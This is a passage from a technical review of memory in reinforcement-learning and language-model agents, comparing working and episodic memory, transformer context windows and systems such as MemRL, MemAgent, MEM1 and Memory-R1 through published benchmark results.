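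No agent did well on the hardest tasks. In the Motion version, where an object changes how it moves, the best agents scored about as well as guessing between two objects. In Multi-Object, the full agent scored 0.69 in training, 0.27 in the interpolation test and 0.10 in the extrapolation test.

The navigation scores also fell sharply, but forgetting may not be the cause. With an invisible goal among buildings, the full agent's score dropped from 30.5 in training to 2.4 in the interpolation test, while people's dropped from 17.4 to 12.4. The test arena was no larger than some in training, but its goals were in quadrants where the agent had never found one. The agent had probably learned to search only the other quadrants. Within a run, it used its memory well, taking shorter routes each time it returned to the goal.

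The better auxiliary loss depended on the task. With a visible goal in the largest arena with buildings, an LSTM with a store earned 12.5 with the reconstruction loss and 3.4 with the contrastive loss, compared with 14.3 for people. The contrastive loss did better in Change Detection and What Then Where. Removing jumpy backpropagation lowered the full agent's performance on five tasks and made little difference on the others.

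### Type of memory or type of training?

These comparisons show which parts the agent needed, but they don't cleanly separate the benefit of episodic memory from the benefit of a better training signal. The learning signal through the LSTM reached back only 20 to 200 steps, depending on the task, whereas jumpy backpropagation could reach any entry still in the store. The LSTM's limit was 20 steps in the two tasks where the store helped most, which gave it little opportunity to learn to keep an image that might return many trials later. The limit was 200 steps in the Passive version of Spot the Difference, where the LSTM did well on its own. Testing the LSTM with longer limits on the image tasks would show how much of the store's advantage comes from the better training signal.

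The feedforward agent with a store also doesn't isolate episodic memory, because it can retrieve its own recent output and pass the information on, which lets the store act partly as a recurrent state. Faulkner and colleagues didn't test a feedforward network with the contrastive loss but no store, so the effects of the loss and the store can't be fully separated in agents without an LSTM.

Tuning was also limited. Every version used the same settings on a given task, many of them first guesses, and each version ran only three times. Shared settings make the comparison fairer, but they may suit some versions better than others. A NeurIPS reviewer thought the results of Faulkner and colleagues showed more about which tasks need which memory than about generalization, and the navigation scores support that view.

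### Learning what to search for

In many of Faulkner and colleagues' tasks, the useful memory resembles the present situation. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent can do when the useful memory doesn't resemble the present. Their simulation is based on the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims until it finds a hidden platform. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and sees only itself and the walls within a 3 × 3 area. It also receives a context vector, a list of random numbers that labels the maze.

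In half of the RL episodes, the agent explores a new maze for five trials. In the other half, it has five trials to exploit what it has learned, each in a maze drawn from the last five it explored. Zheng and colleagues counted how many more steps the agent took than the shortest path required.

The agent's working memory is a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and the agent learns only which inputs to strengthen or weaken. Results from Wang, He and Jin suggest that such a network can hold enough information for many tasks. At the end of each trial, the agent stores the reservoir's state. It later searches these stored states using the same exponential weights as MERLIN, then combines what it retrieves with its current working memory to estimate the value of each action.

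In the first experiment, the agent used its raw input as both key and query. When the context vector was the same during exploring and exploiting, the agent found the platform much more efficiently on its return. When the vector differed, the agent couldn't find the right memory by similarity.

In the second experiment, a fixed matrix W transformed the context vector of every maze during exploration, so the agent had to learn how the original and transformed vectors were related. Suppose maze A has the vector (1, 0), maze B has (0, 1), and W swaps the two numbers. During exploration, A appears as (0, 1) and B as (1, 0). When the agent returns to A and sees (1, 0), a search by similarity favours the memory of B. An agent that learns to swap the numbers back when it writes each key will favour the memory of A, with a weight of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

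An agent that learned its own keys and queries for retrieving memories did significantly better on return visits than agents that retrieved them by sensory similarity or at random. Zheng and colleagues compare this learned retrieval to the prefrontal cortex's control over the hippocampus, and suggest that it could help in applying knowledge to situations that look unrelated. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because one fixed rule linked every pair of contexts.

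The third experiment gave each maze two possible goals, with a different transformation for each, and told the agent which goal to pursue. When trials for the two goals alternated during exploration, the agent learned the right search for only one of them, even with twice the training. It learned both when the trials came in separate blocks, and eventually did as well as the single-goal agent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that several trials with the same goal left the reservoir in a cleaner state, which made a more useful memory. If so, the quality of the agent's working memory limits the quality of its episodic memory. A network with learned gates might need blocks less, since it could learn to clear the old goal from its state.

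### Learning when to retrieve

In the first experiment, agents that could use their memories did worse in new mazes than agents with no store or with misleading context vectors. Exploration also got worse towards the end of the blocked training, as the agent relied more on retrieval. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to interference from irrelevant memories. The search always returns something, even when nothing in the store is relevant, because its weights add up to one. The agent can reduce the result's influence but can't remove it entirely. Wang, Xue and colleagues found a similar problem within working memory, when a summary from an old room slowed their agent in a new one.

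An agent can avoid some of this harm by retrieving memories only when it needs them. In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu, Hasson and Norman trained an LSTM with an episodic memory store and a learned gate that controls retrieval. At each step, the network observed one feature of a situation, such as the weather, and predicted which of four states would come next. It received a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one, and neither for answering "don't know".

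Each test had two halves that depended on the same situation. The experimenters either let the network go straight from the first half to the second or erased its LSTM state in between. In both conditions, the store held the same two memories, one of the first half and one of an unrelated event. The network retrieved much more when its working memory was empty. It adds whatever it retrieves to its LSTM state, so an irrelevant memory can overwrite correct information. When working memory already contains the answer, retrieval carries this risk and has little possible benefit.

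The network also answered "don't know" more often when wrong predictions carried a larger penalty. If a correct prediction adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 4, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent. With a penalty of 4 and an empty working memory, the network answered "don't know" 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent when there was no penalty. It also waited longer before retrieving, which let it observe more features and find the right memory.

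A signal that the situation was familiar made Lu, Hasson and Norman's network retrieve more, and a signal that it was new made the network retrieve less. A similar gate on retrieval might have helped Zheng and colleagues' agent in new mazes. They tried adding a gate in a follow-up, but say only that it might help exploration. Lu, Hasson and Norman's network only makes predictions, so its success doesn't show that an agent could learn such a gate while exploring.

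Irrelevant memories can also harm agents built on language models. In *MementoGUI* (2026), an agent that operates computer interfaces scored 67.7 with working memory alone and 64.5 when it also received random past episodes. With a different underlying model, the scores were 48.3 and 45.7. With both models, the agent scored higher when it received selected episodes instead of random ones. In one setting of *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent did slightly better without memory of earlier RL episodes, perhaps because it kept reusing early mistakes when it had that memory. Combining memories can still help overall. In *BrainMem* (2026), adding working, episodic and semantic memory one at a time raised a robot planner's success rate from 64 to 76 per cent.

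### Choosing what to write

Selective storage can also reduce interference. When Lu, Hasson and Norman's network stored an extra memory halfway through each event, its later predictions got worse. The LSTM state partly reflects how much of an event has passed, so early in the second half it often matched the halfway memory better than the one from the end, even though the halfway memory contained fewer features of the situation. The Memory Recall Agent stores a memory at every step, and its memories could compete in the same way because their keys also depend on an LSTM's output.

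Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) chose memories by rarity in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*. Their agent has an LSTM and a store that it searches much as the Memory Recall Agent does, but it doesn't wipe the store after each run. In their main task, the agent has to find one of ten objects in one of ten maps. Objects and maps both follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank k appears with probability proportional to 1/k². The most common combination appears in about 42 per cent of trials, and the rarest in about one in 24,000.

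To find rare moments, the agent learns to match each image with a distorted copy of itself. It tends to do this worse for images it has seen less often, so a persistently high loss suggests a rare one. The agent smooths this loss over time:

new average = 0.97 × old average + 0.03 × current loss

At regular intervals, it copies the moments with the highest averages into its episodic store. The table gives median success rates in per cent over three training runs, in this grid world and in a three-dimensional one with seven maps and five objects. "All" weights every combination equally, and "rarest" covers the rarest fifth of objects on the rarest fifth of maps.

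| Agent | Grid, as in training | Grid, all | Grid, rarest | 3D, all | 3D, rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.3 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 33.3 |
| LSTM + store | 92.9 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 74.3 | 42.6 |
| LSTM + store + contrastive loss | 94.8 | 52.3 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 43.0 |
| The same, storing rare moments | 98.5 | 66.3 | 25.2 | 80.1 | 55.6 |

The plain LSTM succeeded in 88 per cent of ordinary trials but only 41 per cent of the combinations, which shows how misleading an average over common events can be. Adding a store raised success on the combinations by 10 points, and filling the store with rare moments added another 14. The contrastive loss on its own added only about one point and was useful mainly for choosing what to store.

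The evidence on the rarest cases is weaker. In the grid world, only four combinations are this rare, so a score of 25 per cent probably means the agent had learned one of them. Success on these cases also depended heavily on how many memories the agent retrieved at once. Fernandes and colleagues found that it was 0 per cent with 8 memories, 50 with 16 and 25 with 32.

Fernandes and colleagues' agent ranks moments by the image loss alone, so an unusual view that has nothing to do with the task could take up space in the store. They argue that the agent avoids storing meaningless novelty because reward shapes the LSTM states it saves, but the ranking itself doesn't use reward.

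## Is a transformer's context window working memory or episodic memory?

The Memory Recall Agent has separate parts for working memory and episodic memory, so its designers could remove either one and measure how much performance dropped. A transformer instead uses one mechanism both to hold and to search a stretch of recent input, called the context window. Researchers have variously called this mechanism working memory, episodic memory, or a hybrid of the two.

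### How attention reads the window

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer gives every step in the window its own query, key and value, then uses the current step's query for a key-value lookup over all the steps so far. As in MERLIN, the weights are exponential in similarity. The similarity between a query q and a key k is q · k / √d, where d is the number of entries in each. A layer runs several of these lookups at once, in units called attention heads, and adds their results to a running vector for the current step, called the residual stream. The next layer takes that vector as input, so its lookups can depend on the results of earlier ones.

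No step can attend to a later one, so the keys and values of past steps never need to change. The program stores them in a cache and computes keys and values only for the newest step. Each entry stays unchanged until it drops out of the window.

### The case for each label

The context window resembles working memory because its size is fixed and its contents are available at every step. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) treat what the window provides as working memory. Under the definition based on context length, everything inside the window is also short-term memory.

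The window also resembles episodic memory, because it keeps a separate record of each step after one exposure and retrieves records by similarity. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch et al., 2023) calls its transformer's cache an episodic memory. Faulkner et al. (2019) suggested the hybrid label in a single sentence, without arguing for it.

### Recall from a cue

The best evidence for the episodic label comes from Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*. They studied induction heads, which match the current word to an earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed it. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "table" and makes it a more likely continuation. This is almost the same as recall in Zilli and Hasselmo's agents, which found the most recent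 match for the current observation and stepped forward from there.

People do something similar when they recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains this with a context that changes gradually as each word arrives:

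tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

Here t is the context, c is what the new word adds to it, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its length at 1. The model links each word to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues the word's neighbours. With β = 0.7 and unrelated words, the latest word contributes 0.70 to the context, the one before it 0.50, and the one before that 0.36.

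Ji-An and colleagues found the same preference for near and later neighbours in the attention of induction heads. Across 12 language models, they fitted CMR to the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. In most models, disabling the 10% of heads that most resembled CMR reduced the benefit of earlier text more than disabling random heads did. They caution that some other property of those heads may be responsible.

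However, the comparison doesn't make the window purely episodic. CMR's context is a fading sum of past inputs, much like the state of a linear recurrent unit, so this model of human memory combines a recurrent state with a store of associations. A transformer doesn't need the recurrent state because it labels each entry with its position.

### Capacity and interference

A context window can hold thousands of entries, while human working memory holds about four chunks. Language models nevertheless make human-like errors on the n-back task, which asks whether each letter matches the one n places back. People often respond wrongly to lures, which match a letter at a nearby but incorrect distance. In the 2-back version, the second R in R, T, K, R is a lure because the first R is three places back.

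Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on the n-back task, which requires judging whether an item matches the one n places earlier. Gong measured performance by d′, which is the distance between a model's typical responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 is chance. The median fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back and 0.52 in 6-back. In 2-back, the models accepted as matches a median of 79 per cent of lures, which repeated an item one place away from the correct position, but only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

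Low n-back scores don't always mean poor memory. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, warn that smaller models may have misunderstood the task. Gong therefore checked which value of n best explained each model's answers. The best-fitting value differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder versions.

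An earlier explanation blamed imprecise attention. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained small transformers, most of them with a single layer, and linked their decline to the way attention spreads over more items. If the right entry scores Δ higher than each of K others, its weight is

1 / (1 + K exp(−Δ))

If the right entry's attention score is 4 higher than each competitor's (Δ = 4), softmax gives it 96 per cent of the weight when there are two competitors but only 35 per cent when there are a hundred.

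When the larger models missed a true match in 2-back, by contrast, their most important heads had attended to the wrong place only 16 per cent of the time. Lures did draw attention away from the target, because these heads attended to the current letter wherever it had appeared. The models' internal activity also recorded how far back the letter was, but the models made little use of this information. A simple classifier that read this activity correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches in 2-back.

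Gong then altered the models while they worked. The table gives the median change in d′ across the 2-back, 3-back and 4-back versions.

| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the information about which letters the other items were | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target letter's identity | −1.54 |

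The main difficulty was therefore that other letters interfered when the model used what it had found. The successful change tests the cause but is not a remedy, because the experimenter must already know which item is the target.

The window itself doesn't impose this limit. Small two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on n-back scored between 6.4 and 7.2 with learned position labels, whatever the value of n. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a two-layer transformer could learn such tasks perfectly, while a range of pretrained models fell short. An RL agent trains on its own task, so it need not have the pretrained models' weakness. Gong's pretrained models are also small by current standards, and none is newer than 2024.

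These results support the episodic label. Although n-back is a standard test of working memory, the models approached it by searching for a copy of the current letter. Zilli and Hasselmo had found that recall from the current cue can't solve 2-back, because the agent also needs to know how far back the match occurred.

### Updating

Working memory should replace old information, and the context window differs from it most in this respect. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer", and asked for the latest value of each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, and most errors were values that had since been replaced. The largest models lost accuracy slowly and were still fairly accurate at 400 updates,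 while nearly all the medium-sized models fell to zero accuracy.

Wang and Sun repeated the test with input length held constant, and more updates still reduced accuracy. Larger models resisted interference better, but context window size made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly. In people, by contrast, the harm from outdated items levels off, which Wang and Sun attribute to an ability to detach old associations before storing new ones.

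Researchers disagree about which items interfere most. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports that early information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse in all 39 language models tested. Chattaraj and Raj describe this as the opposite of the human pattern. Xiong and colleagues, however, reported a human-like bias towards recent items. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict.

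Faulkner and colleagues' hybrid label fits these findings best if its two halves refer to different parts of the transformer. The cache is the episodic part, with separate entries that the model finds by content. The residual stream is closer to working memory, because the model combines retrieved items there and other items can interfere. But it lasts for only one step, and the model can carry its contents forward only by reading them back from the cache. Neither part has a gate that deletes outdated information.

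### Gated Transformer-XL

RL agents must learn to use the window from reward, and early transformers often trained unreliably this way. In 2019 Emilio Parisotto and colleagues introduced Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) to make training more stable. It builds on Transformer-XL, a language model that caches the inputs to each layer as well as processing new ones. Each layer can look back L − 1 steps, and its cached inputs already contain information from further back, so N layers can reach

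N(L − 1) + 1

steps in total. Three layers with a window of 256 steps reach 766.

GTrXL moves the standard transformer's layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, so that a copy of each layer's input can pass through unchanged. It also replaces the usual addition with a gate like the GRU's, which mixes the layer's input with new content based on attention's output. Training starts with the gate nearly closed so that the agent can first learn simple reactions that don't need memory. At a setting of 0.12, for example, 88 per cent of the input passes straight through.

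Unlike a GRU's gate, which controls what is kept from one step to the next, GTrXL's gate controls what passes from one layer to the next. GTrXL's gate makes training steadier but deletes nothing from the cache. GTrXL did better than an LSTM in Parisotto and colleagues' tests, though it later failed on the Endless T-Maze even with a single corridor. Pleines and colleagues confirmed that moving the normalisation helps, but the gate brought no improvement in their preliminary tests, which involved little tuning.

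### Memory and credit assignment

An agent that remembers an event must still work out which of its earlier actions earned a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Ni and colleagues separated memory from credit assignment with two versions of the T-maze. In the passive version, the agent sees the signal at the start. It receives a small penalty immediately whenever it fails to keep moving down the corridor, so the only difficulty is remembering the signal. In the active version, the agent has to move one step away from the corridor to see the signal, and it benefits from that move only at the last step.

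The transformer's context window covered the whole run in both versions of the maze. In the passive maze, the transformer remembered the signal for up to 1,500 steps, while an LSTM began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformer assigned credit better than the LSTM over about 100 steps, though, and extra layers helped at around that distance but not at longer ones.

A likely reason is that the window gives the agent access to the signal but doesn't teach it that the detour is worthwhile. The agents learned by adjusting each value estimate towards the estimates that followed it, so information about the final reward had to pass back through the later estimates to reach the first step, and attention to the past doesn't shorten that process.

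The transformer's advantage in memory was also narrower than the passive maze results suggest. In a similar task with images, it did only slightly better than the LSTM, and at long delays both were close to guessing among three colours. It learned more slowly than the LSTM in most simulated robot tasks that needed only a few recent observations. Ni and colleagues tested fairly small networks in 2023, so their findings are better evidence about the two problems than about the limits of today's transformers.

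### Finite and endless tasks

Memory Gym compares a Transformer-XL agent with a GRU on three games, each in a finite and an endless version. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent watches a series of commands and then carries them out in order. The finite version always has ten commands, while the endless version adds one each round and the agent must repeat the whole list. Mystery Path is an invisible-path game like the one in Malegaonkar and colleagues' exploration tests. In Searing Spotlights, the agent collects coins in the dark while avoiding moving lights.

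The table shows average results over five training runs per game. For Endless Mortar Mayhem, the GRU's figure is from its best point in training. Some agents also trained with a reconstruction loss, as HCAM did.

| Test | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Finite games, progress without reconstruction | 83% | 56% |
| Finite games, progress with reconstruction | 82% | 99% |
| Endless Mortar Mayhem, commands carried out | 115 | 17 |
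| Endless Mystery Path, tiles reached | 26 | 20 |
| Endless Searing Spotlights, coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the GRU remembered more than twice as much. This gap is smaller than the gap between the command totals, because the totals count repeated commands. Completing five rounds takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 commands, so an agent that carries out 17 fails on a list of six, while one that carries out 115 fails on a list of fifteen.

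The transformer's runs lasted a little over 400 steps and it could draw on 766, so its reach doesn't explain the gap. Pleines and colleagues tried larger networks and windows without closing the gap, and a GRU with slightly fewer weights than the transformer still scored much higher. Training the transformer to predict its next target position, which the game had to supply, raised its total from 16 commands to as many as 36. Combining this with a better learning rate and information about the current time raised it to 47. Much of the problem was therefore in learning to use the window.

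Pleines and colleagues suggest that outdated cache entries may also have hurt performance. Training changes the agent's weights every 512 steps, so during a long run the cache can contain entries that older weights produced. They didn't test this, and it seems unlikely to explain much in Endless Mortar Mayhem, where the transformer's runs were mostly shorter than 512 steps.

The game also allows a kind of rehearsal, because the agent carries out every old command again in each round and can remember the list from its own recent actions. A GRU can use each repetition to refresh its state, much as a person repeats a phone number to remember it. For the transformer, each repetition adds more similar entries to search. This would help explain why the GRU did so well in the endless version, although nobody has tested it directly.

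### Poor memory or poor training?

A low score in a memory task can come from bad memory or from a network that is hard to train. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by pairing each game with a version in which everything the agent needs is visible. The observability gap is the agent's score in the visible game minus its score in the hidden one. The memory bias is the agent's score in the visible game minus the score of an agent without memory in the same game. A negative bias means that adding memory made the agent worse at a game that doesn't require it.

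The study compared seven memory designs. The table shows average returns for two of them and for an agent without memory, all on the easiest versions of two games.

| Agent | Battleship, visible | Battleship, hidden | Breakout, visible | Breakout, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

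In Breakout, the transformer had a smaller observability gap than the linear unit (0.09 against 0.28), but only because it played badly even when it could see everything. Its memory bias in that game was −0.58 − 0.86 = −1.44. Wang, He and colleagues note that their transformer, unlike the recurrent agents, can't carry information from one stretch of training data to the next. That would hurt it in long games with hidden information, but it doesn't explain poor play in the visible games, which don't need memory. The agents also had a connection that let the policy bypass the memory, so the transformer's failure in the visible games was mainly one of training.

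The linear unit had the best overall return, but Wang, He and colleagues decline to rank the designs because different settings could change the order. They also found that irrelevant past observations influenced value estimates in every design, even in the visible games. Shuffling the first few observations in a pole-balancing game could change a transformer agent's later estimates, so keeping separate records doesn't prevent this.

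Wang, Xue and colleagues also found in 2026 that their recurrent model, a GRU, held up much better over long runs than their full-history transformer.

### What the labels predict

Treating the context window as episodic memory leads to more useful predictions about a transformer agent than treating it as working memory. An agent that has learned what to look for should be able to retrieve a single distinctive observation from anywhere in its window, as in the passive T-maze. Similar entries should also cause more trouble than distance. For example, GTrXL did poorly with eight dances even when they all fitted within its window, while HCAM's grouped records made the right one easier to find.

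The term "working memory" fits a transformer's context window in that the contents are available only for a limited time, but it wrongly suggests that new information replaces old. In cued alternation, the window fills with earlier green trials, and only the latest one shows which way to turn. A designer could test whether the outdated green trials interfere by adding more of them while keeping the delay fixed. If performance falls, a longer window won't help, and the agent needs a way to mark or remove old entries.

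Calling the context window working memory or episodic memory doesn't help predict whether the agent will learn to use it. Transformers failed on both the active T-maze and the visible version of Breakout for reasons that have little to do with what they could remember.

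## How do language-model agents divide the two memories?

A language model keeps nothing between calls unless the program running it supplies the earlier text again, so an agent needs somewhere to store text and a way to choose what the model reads next. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the context window serves as working memory and an external store keeps text that must last longer. Designers often call the store episodic memory when it holds records of past runs. These labels describe the roles of the two parts rather than how they behave, since the window is in some ways more like an episodic store.

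Suppose an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean apple in the fridge. It would use the two memories as follows:

1. Storing: after an earlier task, the agent wrote a summary of what it did and saved it with the original instruction.
2. Retrieving: the agent turns the new instruction into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for saved instructions with similar embeddings.
3. Acting: it copies the matching summaries into the context window. The model then chooses actions one at a time, and the window fills with their results, such as which cupboards were empty.
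4. Revising: once the agent knows whether it succeeded, it saves a new summary and may change the old records.

### How MemRL learns which records help

In the second step, similarity can be a poor guide to which records will help. A record of heating an apple and putting it in the fridge closely resembles the new task but leaves out the washing that the task requires. *MemRL*, from January 2026, uses RL to learn which records are worth retrieving, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each record contains the instruction, a summary of the experience, and a utility Q, which estimates how well tasks go when the agent uses that record.

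The agent first collects a few records whose instructions are similar enough to the new one. It then ranks them by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

and copies the best into the context window. It standardises both quantities beforehand, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that neither dominates because of its scale. In the example below, λ is 0.5, as in the main experiments, and the similarities are invented.

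| Past task | Similarity | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a hot apple in the fridge | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Put a clean tomato in the fridge | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Put a clean cup on the shelf | 0.70 | 0 | −0.72 |

The tomato record comes first although the hot apple is more similar.

After the task, the MemRL agent updates the utility of every record it used, with the value learner's rule from the key-pressing task. New records start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.3. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, two successes raise a record's utility to 0.51, and a failure then lowers it to 0.06. The utility is the value of reading a record, so the language model still has to work out what to do. Neural episodic control, a forerunner of MemRL, stored the value of taking an action.

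A high utility (Q) doesn't prove that a record helped. All the records in the window receive the same reward, so an irrelevant one gains as much as the one that mattered. *MemRL* acknowledges this problem. The update also doesn't compare the result with how the model would have done without the record. If the agent retrieves a record only for easy tasks, its utility will be high even if it contributes nothing. This weakens the finding that success rates rose from 21.5 per cent for records with the lowest utilities to 88.1 per cent for those with the highest.

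The estimates are also noisy. *MemRL* proves that, with a fixed model and a fixed mix of tasks, the average value of Q converges to the expected reward, and its variance is at most α/(2 − α) times the reward's variance. For a record that leads to success 80 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation of Q is about 0.34. A small difference in utility between two records is therefore weak evidence that one is more useful than the other.

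### What MemRL's benchmarks show

In the main tests, agents attempted the same tasks ten times, learning as they went. The experimenters then froze the stores and tested most of them on new tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, taken from the tenth pass for repeated tasks. MemP is an earlier system that condenses successful runs into reusable procedures. The language model differed between benchmarks but was the same within each row.

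| Test | No memory | Similarity only | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, repeated | 48.5 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Coding, new | 48.5 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Operating system, repeated | 67.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| Operating system, new | 67.3 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Database, repeated | 86.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Database, new | 84.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Household, repeated | 77.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
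| Household, new | 83.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, repeated | 35.7 | 43.0 | 52.2 | 57.0 |

Testing on repeated tasks makes the store look more useful than it would be on new ones. In coding, MemRL gained 11 points on repeated tasks and only 2.3 on new ones. The test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, used no new questions, and *MemRL* attributes the gain there to "Runtime Memorization". An agent that learned only from its own earlier attempts at each question did just as well, solving 61.0 per cent at least once in ten passes, compared with 60.6 per cent for MemRL and 52.4 per cent for ten independent attempts without memory.

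The same problem affects a test in which a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, used the store that Gemini 3 Pro had built on the exam. Its score rose from 15.0 to 53.1 per cent. *MemRL* attributes the gain to the transfer of general problem-solving patterns, but the weaker model could retrieve records of the questions it was answering.

MemRL beat the best alternative by about four tasks on new household tasks and by about four on new operating-system tasks. The strongest evidence for learned utilities comes from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same 140 new household tasks. It completed 44 without memory, 44 with MemP and 64 with MemRL. However, that comparison omits retrieval by similarity alone, which had beaten MemP on these tasks with a stronger model.

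Varying the design showed that similarity and utility are both necessary. Performance peaked at λ = 0.5. With similarity alone, the agent couldn't filter out records that looked relevant but didn't help, and results became erratic when utility dominated. Removing the similarity threshold and the standardisation raised the forgetting rate (the share of failures that were on previously solved tasks) from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. On part of the exam, retrieving three records worked better than one or five.

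MemRL also depends on a reliable reward. If an automatic check accepts a wrong solution, the record of that solution gains utility, and the agent can repeat the mistake in later tasks.

### Learning to rewrite a small working memory

MemRL learns what to bring into the context window, but not how to manage what builds up there during a task. Two designs from 2025 use RL to train the model itself to manage that content.

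In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents far longer than its context window of about 8,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The agent reads up to 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, it replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers from the last memory alone. The memory is ordinary text, but it works much like a recurrent state. The question stays in the context window throughout, so the agent can look for relevant information as it reads.

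The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The agent makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If one attempt in four is correct, training strengthens every memory rewrite in that attempt by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and weakens every rewrite in the others by 0.25, regardless of which rewrite kept or lost the crucial fact.

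The table shows accuracy in per cent for three models with 14 billion parameters. The third can in theory process a million tokens at once.

| Document length in tokens | MemAgent | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5, long-context version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The longest documents required about 700 rewrites, although MemAgent had trained on documents of only about 60,000 tokens. It did no worse when some key facts came at the very start and others at the very end. Without RL, the same procedure still beat the original models, but its accuracy fell substantially as documents got longer.

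Some of MemAgent's lead comes from practice at the task, because Yu and colleagues generated the test questions in the same way as its training questions. Every score is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each is based on only 128 questions. On a more varied set of documents, MemAgent averaged 51.0, compared with 42.0 for the model it started from and 50.7 for a larger model trained to reason over long texts.

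*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent that chooses its own searches. At each turn, the model writes an internal state that combines notes with reasoning, then searches or answers. Once the model has written the next state, the program deletes the older text. Zhou and colleagues liken this reasoning to Baddeley and Hitch's working memory. The comparison fits because the model uses the state both to hold information and to work on it. The reward depends only on exactly correct answers. It includes no bonus for brevity because the deletions already force the agent to keep what it needs.

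Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1 on pairs of questions, then tested it on up to 16 at once. The table gives the average number of correct answers and the largest amount of text in the window during the 16-question test. A-MEM is an external store that the agent can search after the program has deleted its older text.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
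| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, older text deleted | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with A-MEM | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1,880 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 |
| MEM1 (7B) | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

With 16 questions, MEM1 answered only two, though that was about 3.5 times as many as a model twice its size. Memory may not have been the only limit, because agents had at most 20 turns, barely more than one search per question, and many questions needed at least two searches.

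### Learning to edit a lasting store

MemAgent and MEM1 discard their notes when the task ends. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to maintain a memory store over many conversations. For each new piece of information, a memory manager looks up related entries and chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing.

In one conversation, a man named Andrew mentioned adopting a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treated the second statement as a correction, deleting the entry about Buddy and adding one about Scout. The trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs.

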